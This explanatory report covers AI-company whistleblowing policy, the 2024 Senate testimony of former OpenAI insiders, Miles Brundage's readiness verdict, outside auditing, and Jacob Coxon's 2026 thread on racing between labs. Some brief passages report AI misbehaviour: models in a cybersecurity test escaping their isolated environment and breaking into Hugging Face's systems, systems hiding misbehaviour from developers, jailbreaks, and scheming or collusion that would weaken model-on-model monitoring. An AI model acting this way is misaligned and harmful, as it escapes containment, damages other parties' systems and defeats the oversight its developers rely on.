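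OpenAI maintained that it had never tried to stop staff from talking to regulators. The whistleblowers' lawyer said that the SEC had responded, but The Washington Post could not determine whether the agency had opened an investigation (*OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*). No outcome appears to have become public since.

Companies have met the second principle only in part. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024, and OpenAI (2026) describes a revised version. It lets staff report anonymously at any hour, forbids retaliation and confirms their right to go to government agencies. The company's own compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reports of possible violations, and some issues may reach the board's audit committee. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticised the earlier version because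 the lawyers who receive a complaint might also have to defend the company against it, and the revision does not remove that conflict.

Anthropic followed in December 2025 with a narrower policy, which covers suspected breaches of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Staff can report anonymously through an outside firm's software. Reports go to the executive responsible for the framework, or to Anthropic's president if they concern that executive. AIWI, a Berlin organisation that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, wrote in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) that Anthropic was the first frontier company to commit publicly to monitoring and reviewing how its whistleblowing system works. AIWI found that Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and Mistral had published nothing or only fragments of their whistleblowing policies.

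Internal channels also carry a risk for the people who use them. AIWI cites figures that 95% of the retaliation cases the SEC has documented involved people who first reported internally. But most whistleblowers start inside the company, including 75% of those in successful SEC cases in 2021, so the 95% figure is a weaker reason to go straight to a regulator than it first appears. The gap between the two figures is more informative than the 95% alone, although they describe different groups of people.

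Progress on the third principle, a culture of open criticism, is harder to measure. Staff speak more openly than in 2024, and Hubinger and Samuel Marks have both criticised the state of alignment under their own names while working at Anthropic. However, companies do not always welcome outside scrutiny. When AIWI campaigned for companies to publish their policies, it received a cease-and-desist letter from one that it has not named.

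OpenAI has rejected the fourth principle. Its 2026 statement says that current and former employees still may not reveal trade secrets, except in disclosures protected by law, and cites the technology's importance to national security. Anyone who wants to share confidential information about a risk therefore has to rely mainly on the law for protection.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first US state law specifically to protect AI whistleblowers. It narrows the gap the signatories had identified by imposing transparency duties on frontier companies. An employee who sees a company breach those duties now has an illegal act to report. But Transformer notes that the law covers fewer kinds of worker than SB 1047, a bill the governor had vetoed a year earlier, and sets a higher threshold for the information it protects. Anthropic supported SB 53, although The Information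 reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have both lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that these could expose trade secrets.

No equivalent federal law has followed. U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025. It would forbid employers from punishing staff for reporting AI security vulnerabilities or violations. Speaking about federal protections in general, policy analyst Iskander Haykel told Transformer that a law built around existing offences, or even around public health, might not cover someone worried about a more unusual danger such as AI persuasion. Within weeks of the bill's introduction, 22 whistleblower and AI groups supported it. It was still in the Senate's health and labour committee in June 2026, when LegisLetter's *S. 1792* listed one of the committee's 23 members as a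 cosponsor.

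## What former insiders told the US Senate in 2024

On 17 September 2024, William Saunders and Helen Toner testified under oath about OpenAI at a hearing of the Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, chaired the hearing, and Josh Hawley was the senior Republican. It was the subcommittee's sixth hearing on AI in that Congress, according to *Blumenthal & Hawley to Hold Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, a notice from Blumenthal's office. The other two witnesses, Margaret Mitchell and David Evan Harris, had worked at Google and Meta and mostly raised different concerns.

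*Transcript* (Hendrix, 2024) reproduces the whole session, including the oath. Knowingly lying to Congress under oath is a federal crime, so the witnesses risked more than they would have by posting on X. They also spoke under their own names, unlike the people who had described OpenAI's computing budget to Kahn, and senators could ask them what they meant. But neither Saunders nor Toner produced internal documents, and nobody from OpenAI was there to challenge them. The oath also required only honesty, so a witness who sincerely misremembered something, or whose forecast failed, would not have committed perjury. It is therefore some reason to believe Saunders about what he saw at OpenAI, but it doesn't make his forecast more likely to be right.

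### Saunders's three-year forecast

Saunders worked for three years on OpenAI's alignment team, which later became the Superalignment team, and resigned in February 2024. In his written testimony, he called it "plausible that an AGI system could be built in as little as three years", but said that there were still significant gaps to close.

Saunders's main evidence was o1, which OpenAI had announced a few days earlier. As a teenager, he had spent years training for an international computer science competition. He said the new system had gone from failing to qualify for it to winning a gold medal, which was better than he had done.

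OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs*, the announcement of o1, gives a less impressive result for the same contest, the International Olympiad in Informatics. A version of o1 with extra training in programming scored 213 points, in the 49th percentile, under the same rules as the human contestants, who had ten hours for six problems and up to 50 submissions per problem. It passed the gold threshold, with 362.14 points, only when OpenAI allowed it 10,000 submissions per problem, a condition Saunders left out.

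But he was right about the direction of progress. A year later, an OpenAI system reached a gold-medal score within the 50-submission limit, using general-purpose models that the company had not trained for the contest, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score*. Contest problems are still a narrow basis for forecasting AGI, because they take hours and have answers that a computer can check, which is not true of most human jobs.

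Saunders gave a number for his forecast only at the end of the hearing, when Blumenthal asked the witnesses to predict when AI would be as smart as people. Hendrix records him saying that he had put the odds of something "catastrophically dangerous" arriving within about three years at 10% or more. He added that many people at OpenAI talked about similar odds, and that "it's probably going to be longer". Since he thought it would probably take longer, he must have put the chance below 50%. He was also describing a different event, since a system could be catastrophically dangerous without being able to do most jobs.

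Most press coverage left out the 10% figure. The Decoder's *AGI system could be built in as little as three years* and TechTarget's *Former OpenAI associates fear AGI, lack of U.S. AI policy* reported the three years and the remaining gaps, but not the probability. A reader could easily have concluded that Saunders expected AGI by 2027. Even a 10% chance was enough for his argument. He said he had not felt comfortable working for an organisation that would not take such a chance seriously and prepare for it as fully as possible. The three years end in September 2027, so the forecast was still unresolved at the end of 2026.

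### Security at OpenAI

Saunders said that during his time at OpenAI there were "long periods" when security holes would have let him "or hundreds of other engineers" bypass access controls and steal the company's most advanced systems, including GPT-4. He did not say that anyone had done so, and his knowledge was seven months old by the time of the hearing.

As an engineer, Saunders was a good witness to what he could have taken himself, and he would have known roughly how many colleagues had the same access. But he gave no dates and did not describe the security vulnerabilities. No senator asked him whether he had reported them or whether OpenAI had since fixed them, so the hearing produced little evidence beyond his own statement.

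He told Blumenthal that such holes might last because OpenAI had a goal called "maintaining research velocity" and was reluctant to adopt more secure systems that would slow its researchers down or make extra work for them.

In July, five U.S. senators had already asked OpenAI how it would stop foreign adversaries from stealing a model and whether employees had raised concerns about its cybersecurity. Jason Kwon replied, according to NDTV, that OpenAI was dedicated to "rigorous safety protocols at every stage of our process" and that staff had ways to raise concerns.

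The day before the hearing, OpenAI was more specific in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), saying it was working on "expanded internal information segmentation", more staff for round-the-clock security and further investment in protecting its research infrastructure. Segmentation is a sensible remedy for the problem Saunders described because it limits what any one employee can access. The update did not address whether hundreds of engineers could once have stolen GPT-4. It is quite possible that Saunders was right about the past and that OpenAI was fixing the problem.

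### Testing and launch dates

Saunders credited OpenAI with pioneering some of the tests for dangerous capabilities, but said it had "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor". He saw "a real risk" that it would miss important dangers in future systems. He said that o1 was the first system to show steps towards a biological weapons risk, because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. He treated helping a novice make a weapon as a more serious stage still to come.

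He said the trouble began when OpenAI started promising customers a release date. According to him, the company then decided how much safety work to do in the time left, and office politics influenced that decision.

Toner gave the May 2024 launch of GPT-4o as an example. OpenAI launched the model the day before a Google event that the company knew might upstage it, and people inside OpenAI had since complained that the company could not fully carry out the safety work it had promised. She and Saunders had both left by then, so neither saw these events directly.

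The Washington Post reported the details in July 2024, in an article the Sun Journal reprinted. Three people familiar with the matter said members of the safety team felt pressure to rush a new testing process to meet the launch date. The company invited staff to a launch party before testing began, and testers then fitted the evaluations into a single week.

OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held told the Post that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful for its teams, and that it had held back some features for further safety work. An unnamed representative of the preparedness team, which was responsible for the tests, said that one week was enough to complete them. The team had done dry runs and lined up human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It had also agreed with OpenAI's leaders that if the tests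 found anything alarming, the company would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

This is a decent reply to the accusation that OpenAI skipped its tests, but a much weaker one to Saunders and Toner's claim that launch dates determined how much time safety work got. The representative admitted that the timing had been "squeezed", and had warned OpenAI's internal safety advisers that they would have little time to analyse the results. The fallback plan also allowed the company to keep its launch date whatever the tests found. OpenAI promised to allow more time in future.

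On 16 September, OpenAI also announced that its Safety and Security Committee would become an independent committee of the board, chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, with the authority to delay a release until safety concerns were dealt with. Morris (2024) reported in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board*, on the day of the hearing, that Altman had left the committee. The power to delay a release is the right kind of answer to a complaint about deadlines, if the committee is willing to use it. Outsiders still had trouble judging whether it was willing two years later, when Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI in a letter when the committee had learned of breaches involving the company's AI agents and whether the company had rejected any of the committee's recommendations.

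### Whether OpenAI would be ready

Saunders told the senators that "OpenAI will say that they are improving", but that he and other employees who had resigned "doubt they will be ready in time". He had the same doubt about the rest of the industry, because every company had the same reasons to hurry.

Blumenthal read out part of Jan Leike's resignation thread and asked whether the witnesses agreed with it. Saunders, who had worked under Leike, explained what he thought was missing. OpenAI would first need security good enough to prevent the theft of a dangerous system before anyone had worked out what it could do. It would then need a way to release a system that was useful to millions of people but could also help someone build a biological weapon. That was hard because users could jailbreak every existing system, or talk it out of its safeguards. Finally, it would need a way to handle models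 that might be smarter than the people supervising them.

He later said, "I also do believe we can figure out how to make this technology safe." He worried most that companies would leave the preparation until the last minute, when they had already spent billions of dollars on a system and strongly wanted to release it.

### What Toner could see from the board

Toner mainly discussed how differently people inside and outside the companies thought about AGI. She said people in Washington often treated it as science fiction or marketing, while the companies' scientists and engineers considered it "an entirely serious goal". Many of them thought it was achievable within 10 or 20 years, and some within one to three. She added that some of the people building it thought it could be disastrous, and quoted Dario Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25% chance that something would go catastrophically wrong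 "on the scale of human civilization".

Toner based this on her two and a half years on OpenAI's board and her many contacts in the industry. Her account is good evidence that such beliefs were common, though she did not say how common. It is weaker evidence that AGI was near, because people who have staked their careers on a technology may overrate its prospects. Toner did not vouch for their estimates, writing, "I do not know how long we have to prepare." She also did not know how hard it would be to control such a system. She argued that the government should prepare even if the shortest estimates were wrong, because companies were spending billions of dollars trying to build AGI and seemed to be making progress.

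Toner was more guarded about OpenAI itself. Confidentiality limited what she could say, and when Blumenthal asked how she had learned that internal guardrails were fragile, she cited only cases the press had already covered. Besides GPT-4o, she mentioned Microsoft's early release of GPT-4 in India, which she said had reached tens of thousands of users and which Rosie Campbell later described in court. Toner was on the board for much of that period, so her account of the India release carries more weight than her account of GPT-4o, but it added little new information.

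Hawley read her Altman's 2023 assurance to the same subcommittee that OpenAI tested its systems extensively before release and brought in outside experts, and asked whether it was accurate. She said the company's activities could accurately be described that way, but for her the issue was how much testing was enough and who decided. A company can truthfully say that its safety team worked on a product whether the team helped design it or received it a couple of weeks before the deadline.

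Hawley then asked whether OpenAI was doing enough to protect the public. Toner said it depended entirely on how fast the company's research progressed. She had "serious concerns" if OpenAI's most aggressive predictions were right and was "somewhat less concerned" if they were wrong.

### Mitchell and Harris

Mitchell, who had worked on AI ethics at Google and was then at the AI company Hugging Face, was sceptical of AGI as a goal. She said she did not know what it would mean for a system to have human-level intelligence, and preferred systems built for specific tasks, which developers could test more rigorously. Her main concerns were biased data, the use of people's work without consent, and developers' limited understanding of how training data shapes a model's behaviour. She agreed with Saunders and Toner about incentives, saying that employees who work on safety struggle to win promotion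 because they cannot prove that they prevented a problem.

Harris had worked at Facebook and Meta on election interference and responsible AI, on two teams that no longer existed. He spoke mostly about deepfakes, elections and sexual images of children. He said that voluntary self-regulation did not work, and that technology lobbyists in California had persuaded legislators to replace "shall" with "may" at the last moment, which left bills with no force.

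### What the witnesses asked for

The witnesses proposed a long list of measures, many of which overlapped:

- Legal protection for whistleblowers. Saunders wanted it to cover serious risks to society as well as suspected crimes, with a clear point of contact in government.
- Testing by outsiders. Saunders asked for it before and after release, with the results shared. Toner suggested a federal authority to license auditors.
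- Transparency. Toner wanted developers of high-stakes systems to disclose their safety tests, the systems they used internally and any incidents.
- An independent oversight body, which Saunders supported, and licences for AI developers, which Harris wanted. Both were in a framework that Blumenthal and Hawley had drafted.
- Clear rules on who is liable when AI causes harm, from Toner and Harris.
- Labels or hidden marks on AI-generated content, mainly from Harris.
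- Public funding for research on how to measure AI and make it safe, from Toner and Mitchell, and faster government hiring of technical experts, from Toner.

The witnesses favored some kinds of rules more than others. Mitchell warned that regulating the details of development could backfire. For example, a ban on inferring people's gender might stop a developer from checking whether a model discriminated by gender.

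The senators spent much of their time on other matters. Dick Durbin asked whether the government had the expertise to regulate AI. John Kennedy pressed Harris on what licences would achieve and why existing liability law was not enough. Amy Klobuchar asked about payment for journalism and fake election videos. Alex Padilla asked about OpenAI's and Anthropic's new testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, and Marsha Blackburn asked about Meta's use of personal data.

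Hawley and Blumenthal raised the objection that regulation would help China or hold back innovation. Toner called competition with China "an all-purpose excuse to not regulate", and said that Chinese companies faced heavy regulation of their own and trouble getting advanced chips. Saunders argued that a large AI disaster would harm innovation more than rules would, and pointed to the harm Chernobyl had done to nuclear power. He proposed adding requirements only when tests showed that a system had reached a dangerous level of capability, so most systems would be exempt.

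Harris thought it might not matter much when AGI arrived. He had attended conferences with researchers who feared that AI would wipe out humanity, and found that they wanted almost the same policies as he did. Blumenthal agreed that the date was unimportant, since Congress needed to act on existing abuses anyway. That is a good argument for outside testing and whistleblower protection, which would help whether AGI arrives soon or late. It works less well for the problem Saunders had worked on at OpenAI, that a system might hide its misbehaviour from its developers, because labelling fake videos does nothing to prevent that.

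## The claim that no company is ready, and neither is the world

Miles Brundage used to hold a view close to Harris's. He argued that forecasting AI might not be the best use of people's time, since many of the right policies hardly depend on timing. By the time he left OpenAI in October 2024, he had decided that timing mattered, because most policymakers would not act until the situation looked urgent. In the post explaining his departure, he wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready", and that the world was not ready either. Unlike Leike, Kokotajlo and Saunders, he did not accuse OpenAI's managers of neglecting safety.

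### What the verdict rested on

Brundage had worked at OpenAI for more than six years, first as a policy researcher, then as head of policy research, and finally as senior adviser for AGI readiness. In that last job, he advised the executives and board on how prepared the company was. His teams had also started OpenAI's external red teaming, in which outsiders try to make a model misbehave before its release. They had led work on its first system cards, which are reports describing a model's risks and tests.

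But Brundage did not publish his list of what was missing. He wrote only that he had told the executives and the board "a fair amount" about the gaps and what OpenAI needed to do. Readers therefore got an expert's conclusion about OpenAI without most of his reasons. He probably knew less about the other labs he judged, since he had spent those six years at OpenAI.

He was much more specific about why the world was not ready. He wrote that the US agency overseeing exports of advanced chips was severely understaffed and underfunded, and he wanted Congress to fund enough staff for the government to know where the chips ended up. He thought the existing proposals for handling international competition over AI were especially bad or vague. He also expected dozens of companies to have systems capable of posing catastrophic risks within a few years at most, which left little time to set up new institutions.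 Outsiders could check much of this themselves, so his claim about the world was easier to test than his claim about OpenAI.

Brundage added that he did not think his verdict was "a controversial statement among OpenAI's leadership". His acknowledgements provide some evidence for this, since he thanked Sam Altman and Jason Kwon for their input on earlier versions of the post. If those versions contained the verdict, neither man persuaded him to remove it. Their input is also a reason to be careful about the post's friendly tone, because an author is unlikely to put his harshest criticism in a draft that the chief executive comments on.

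### Ready now, or on track to be ready

OpenAI's leaders could accept the verdict because it concerned only the present. Suppose a town is building a school that is due to open in September, and in March it has no roof. The builder will happily agree that it is not ready for children, since it may still be exactly on schedule. To find out whether it will be ready in September, a visitor would need to know what work remains, how fast the builders are going and whether the opening date is firm. Even a school that lacks only a fire escape may be late if nobody has ordered one.

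For AGI, most of that further information is missing. Nobody has a full list of the remaining work, because nobody knows what it will take to align a system much more capable than its supervisors. The date is uncertain too. In May 2026, Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark wrote that an AI system able to develop its own successor could arrive "within the next two years, and possibly sooner" (Clark 2026, *Import AI 458*). Someone who expects such a system in 2045 could reasonably call a company on track when someone who shares Clark's timeline might not. A town can also postpone the opening of a school, and whether an AI company is on track depends partly on whether it would hold back a finished model.

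Brundage did not predict whether companies and the world would become ready, since he thought that depended on such things as safety culture and regulation. He thought the gaps were large enough to keep him working on AI policy for the rest of his career. But in another post from that autumn, which Reletter lists, he wrote that succeeding at AI governance "seems doable" and "just takes a lot of work".

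In 2024 he had been mildly encouraged about OpenAI's culture, and counted recent additions to its board as steps in the right direction. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, judged the culture much more harshly when he quit in October 2026 after three and a half years. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he wrote that AI firms were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI rushed from one launch to the next, leaving too little room for care. He told Simon that the company's "culture is broken" (*Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026). OpenAI responded that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

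Robinson's complaint, unlike Brundage's, is an accusation, and it bears directly on whether OpenAI was on track. A company whose culture worsens as its models improve is falling behind, however many safety measures it adds. Robinson saw the launches up close until two years after Brundage left. He is still only one witness, and OpenAI's reply does not address the pace he described.

In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (Windows on Theory, 2026), OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak was fairly hopeful about the companies' technical work but not about society. He wrote that models had arguably outgrown reliable human supervision, but that alignment was still improving and developers could use models to monitor other models because they saw little sign of scheming or collusion. He called society's position "the worst news", since it was not ready for AI and "not showing signs of getting ready".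 Barak therefore agreed with half of Brundage's verdict, that the world was not ready, and went further because he thought society was not on track to be ready either.

### Why Brundage left

Brundage gave three main reasons for leaving OpenAI and did not rank them. First, he lacked the time and freedom to publish on every topic he cared about. OpenAI was so prominent, and people reviewed its publications from so many angles, that he wrote that "the constraints have become too much". Second, he wanted to be less biased and to be seen that way, because he thought people were right to question policy ideas from someone with a financial interest in the industry. Third, he had done much of what he set out to do. He had advised the executives on OpenAI's own readiness, and he thought he could do more for the world's readiness from outside.

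He called OpenAI "an exciting place for many kinds of work" and wrote that in many or most cases people should take a job there. He especially recommended safety and security roles, but also capabilities research, provided the researcher used their influence to make the work safer. This advice is consistent with his verdict that no company was ready. He thought the character of the staff mattered a great deal because regulation left most decisions to the companies, and that an unready company had a greater need for careful people.

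His farewell message to colleagues, which Obsolete's *End of an Era* reproduces, was more urgent than the post. He told them that OpenAI had "only so much time" to improve its culture and processes before much more powerful systems arrived, and that it would make bad decisions if staff gave in to groupthink. He thought people almost always overestimate the downsides of raising a concern. He wrote this five months after OpenAI's exit contracts became public, so some of his colleagues may have doubted it.

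Several outlets nevertheless reported Brundage's exit as a protest. Beebom's *OpenAI Exodus Continues* counted it as one more departure. Fortune noted that others at OpenAI had run into trouble over their research before him, and that Altman had once rebuked Helen Toner over a paper that implicitly criticised the company. Obsolete concluded that OpenAI had been policing his publications too harshly. Brundage himself said he had not always agreed with OpenAI's decisions about what staff could publish, but he considered some limits reasonable and had helped write the policy. He did not say that the company had blocked any particular paper.

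*Obsolete* also argued, more persuasively, that someone who thinks OpenAI neglects safety but could still improve has a reason to keep quiet, because a public attack would discourage other careful people from joining. Brundage's remarks about culture fit that theory, but they fit equally well with his having meant what he wrote, as *Obsolete* acknowledged. The theory could also be used to read almost any polite farewell as a hidden protest. A more concrete reason to discount some of his warmth is that OpenAI had offered his next venture funding, free use of its models and early access to new ones, and he had not yet decided whether to accept.

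### What became of the readiness work

When OpenAI disbanded the AGI Readiness team, the team's economists moved to a group under the company's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. Brundage worked on handing some projects to a new Mission Alignment team under Joshua Achiam, a researcher who had called part of the Right to Warn letter "obviously crazy".

Rosie Campbell left later that year. She had joined in 2021 to help set up safety policies for outside developers building on OpenAI's models, then worked closely with Brundage on issues such as testing for dangerous capabilities and governing AI agents. In a message to colleagues, she praised the company for supporting this "slightly weird kind of policy research". But with Brundage gone and the team dissolved, she no longer saw a place for herself to do it there. Some of the past year's changes had also unsettled her, as had the loss of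 so many people who had shaped the company's culture. She urged those who stayed to take seriously that OpenAI's approach to safety might not be enough for the far more powerful systems they expected within the decade.

The Mission Alignment team lasted about sixteen months. In February 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that OpenAI had moved the team's seven employees to other teams and made Achiam "chief futurist". According to Data Phoenix, an OpenAI spokesperson described this as routine reorganisation in a fast-moving company and said the staff were doing similar work in their new roles. Data Phoenix noted that OpenAI had not disclosed the roles.

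The team's name made its closure sound worse than it was. OpenAI (2026) described Achiam's job as helping the company with "defining and evangelizing the mission", which is different from the technical work of aligning AI systems. Closing the team would not in itself have taken any researchers away from that work. Achiam then left OpenAI in July 2026. He told staff that no single incident had prompted his departure, and he planned to keep working on safe AI outside the major labs, according to AInauten's *OpenAI’s Chief Futurist Is Leaving the Company* (2026), a summary of reporting by Wired.

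A company can close a team and lose very little if the same people carry on with the same work. Some of the work may improve. OpenAI's economists, for instance, gained a chief economist to report to. Campbell's departure is better evidence of a loss than the closure, because she had done the work and could find nowhere inside OpenAI to continue it. Whatever projects Brundage handed to Achiam had also lost two teams and then Achiam himself in less than two years. OpenAI could address much of this concern by publishing who does the work now and what they have produced.

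Brundage's role was harder to divide among departments. A biologist in any department can assess biological risks, but someone has to put the assessments together and tell the board whether the company as a whole is ready. The same problem came up in August 2026, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, wrote that OpenAI had divided the work by subject and that no single team now had an overview of all the risks. OpenAI denied disbanding the team. It said its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

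The two sides seem to agree on most of the arrangement but to differ over whether "disbanded" is a fair word for it. OpenAI says that one person, Jain, does have an overview of all the work, but she was new to the role. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported that OpenAI had named her interim head of safety systems only in July, when Johannes Heidecke left that job and the company put its safety teams under a vice president of research and safety.

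### From advising a company to auditing it

Since leaving, Brundage has worked on how outsiders could judge a company's readiness without relying on the company's claims or his own. In May 2025 he argued that policy should pay more attention to a company's overall safety and security practices, and less to the properties of individual AI systems. A model can pass all its tests even if the company's security is too weak to prevent someone from stealing it.

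In January 2026, Brundage launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that aims to make outside audits of frontier AI effective and universal. Its founding paper, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), came out the same month. It proposed that auditors verify companies' claims about safety and security, and compare their systems and practices with relevant standards. Auditors would need deep but secure access to information that companies do not publish. Steven Adler, who had called the AGI race a very risky gamble, was a coauthor.

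According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the paper defines four "AI Assurance Levels", from limited to very high assurance. At each higher level, auditors get more access and examine more. A reader deciding how far to trust a clean report would therefore know how much the auditor had been able to see.

Audits like these could test the claim that a company is not ready now, which in 2024 rested on Brundage's word. They would be less useful for judging whether the company is on track, because a series of audits could show how fast it was improving but not how long it had left to prepare. Auditors also need a standard to compare a company with, and nobody can yet write one for aligning superintelligence. Auditing companies would also do little about gaps in the world's readiness, such as understaffing at the export agency.

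AVERI accepts free use of AI models from frontier developers but no cash, according to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026). This partly settles the question of independence that Brundage left open in 2024, though the free use still has some value. He expects demand for audits to come from insurers and AI companies as well as from regulation. He has reason not to rely on regulation alone, because the new state laws in California and New York have weaknesses, which he discussed in an April 2026 interview in *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026).

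In November 2026 OpenAI began a pilot in which four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, assess its work in a secure environment on its premises. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems as the subjects, which is much narrower than Brundage's idea of auditing a whole organisation. Altman had said he would give outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive.

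## The charge that competition prevents any company from preparing

Audits of the kind Brundage proposes could show how carefully a company works today, but they could not stop a less careful competitor from overtaking it. Some former staff think the fear of falling behind keeps every company from preparing properly. Steven Adler made that argument in January 2025. Jacob Coxon made a similar one when he resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, and his post on X reached far more people. Two days later, Forlini (2026) put its views at over 150 million.

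### Coxon's thread

Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematics graduate, joined OpenAI in 2023, worked on GPT-4o among other projects, and moved to Anthropic in 2026, according to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*. At both companies he researched pretraining, the stage in which a model acquires its general abilities by learning to predict huge amounts of text. Most of the prominent researchers who had left with warnings worked on safety, but Coxon had helped make the models more capable and, unlike Leike, had no safety team of his own to defend.

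His thread had seven posts, which *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces in full. In the first, he said that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly, and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". In the second, he told readers not to underestimate the technology. He expected that there would soon be superhuman systems that could hack anything, transform any field overnight and acquire real power and resources.

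In the third post he wrote that AI's developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He denied that this was a marketing stunt. He said that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press, but that he had heard the same people express fear in private.

He named none of them, so outsiders can't compare what any one executive says in the two settings. Samuel Marks, who still works at Anthropic, gave the claim some support, writing that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", as Nolan reported. The claim is weaker for OpenAI, because Coxon told TIME that leaks had made people there guarded and their executives' true views harder to discern, in an interview that The Bhutanese reprinted as *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*. The public statements are also fairly alarming. Sam Altman and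 Dario Amodei both signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. When a journalist dismissed Coxon's thread as "doomer posting", Coxon himself pointed to what chief executives say openly.

The fourth post addressed why people who believe this keep building. Coxon said many at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He said Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first", because they believed no one else would act responsibly. He later told TIME that OpenAI had many more people who were there only for the money or had not thought much about the consequences. His complaint about OpenAI is therefore partly about its culture, as Leike's was. The problem he describes at Anthropic is harder to fix, because hiring more thoughtful people would not help.

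In the fifth post, Coxon called accepting the race a "hubristic gamble" that nobody should launch from a private company's internal Slack chat. He argued that trying to solve alignment at top speed should require "extraordinary confidence" that there was no better option. He also used the word "endgame". He told the Wall Street Journal that his colleagues commonly used it, along with "crunchtime", to describe the approach of self-improving models.

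Coxon was more hopeful in the sixth post. In July, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Coxon thought such "warning shots" had made it more realistic for US labs to agree on pacing, or deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance. But he did not think the world was on track to prevent a global race. Doing so might require costly measures, such as a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

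In the last post, he asked researchers at the labs whether they wanted to start training a superintelligence "without a rigorous understanding of its mind". He also asked whether they should stay quiet because it was happening anyway, or call for different conditions.

### How far he accused Anthropic

The day after the thread, Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he was worried about what it would do later. He said that "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners" or skip steps in overseeing the models. *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that Coxon told WIRED that Anthropic was "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI and that he did not believe it was currently cutting corners. He also told CNN that today's AI was not yet a threat to civilisation.

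This seems to conflict with what he had just written, that neither company was acting responsibly. The statements are consistent if he considers it irresponsible to try to build self-improving superintelligence under these conditions, however well the company runs its tests. But someone who read only his first post could easily have thought he was reporting misconduct at Anthropic, when he was predicting that the company would cut corners.

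The fact that he saw no compromise is only weak evidence that there was none. By his own account he had been at Anthropic for just four months, and a pretraining researcher does not normally run safety tests or decide on releases. In February, before he arrived, Anthropic had abandoned a unilateral commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to The Next Web. One would expect competition to weaken such a commitment, because it binds a company whatever its rivals do.

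Coxon gave up his Anthropic equity by leaving after four months, because staff have to stay six months before their stock vests. He told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still holds equity in OpenAI, the company he judged more harshly.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, gave the two companies grades that roughly match his comparison. In its Summer 2026 index, Anthropic got a C+ overall, the highest of any company, and OpenAI got a C. Both got a D+ for existential safety, the category closest to Coxon's concern. The index grades policies, governance and disclosures, and it used evidence only up to 3 June, so it does not reflect the Hugging Face attack.

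### Why careful companies speed up

The Next Web described the situation as a trap in which no company thinks it can stop alone, because stopping would give the lead to whichever company worries least. This can happen even if no company is greedy or careless, as a hypothetical example shows.

Suppose that two companies care only about avoiding a disaster, and each believes that it is the more careful one. Each thinks that if it builds superintelligence first, the chance of disaster is 4% if it takes its time and 8% if it hurries. It thinks the chances are 20% and 30% if its rival gets there first. When both move at the same speed, each has an even chance of winning. When only one hurries, that one wins. Either company would then calculate the overall chance of disaster as follows:

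| | Rival takes its time | Rival hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **Company takes its time** | 12% | 30% |
| **Company hurries** | 8% | 19% |

If the rival takes its time, hurrying cuts the risk from 12% to 8%, because the company makes sure that it reaches AGI first. If the rival hurries, hurrying cuts the risk from 30% to 19%. Hurrying therefore looks safer whatever the rival does. The rival reasons the same way and also hurries, so both companies face what each considers a 19% risk, though both would have preferred the 12% risk of going slowly together.

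A simple promise to slow down would not solve this. Each company would still estimate that it could reduce the risk from 12% to 8% by secretly breaking the promise, and each knows that the other could reason the same way. The companies would need a way to check on each other and a penalty for cheating.

The example depends heavily on distrust. The two companies cannot both be the more careful one, so at least one of them is wrong. If each thought its rival was equally careful, going slowly together would carry a 4% risk and hurrying would raise it to 8%, so neither would have a safety reason to race. Coxon told Mills that there "sometimes" seemed to be "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", which helped to justify pushing ahead. If he is right, the companies are racing partly because of a mistake that better information could correct.

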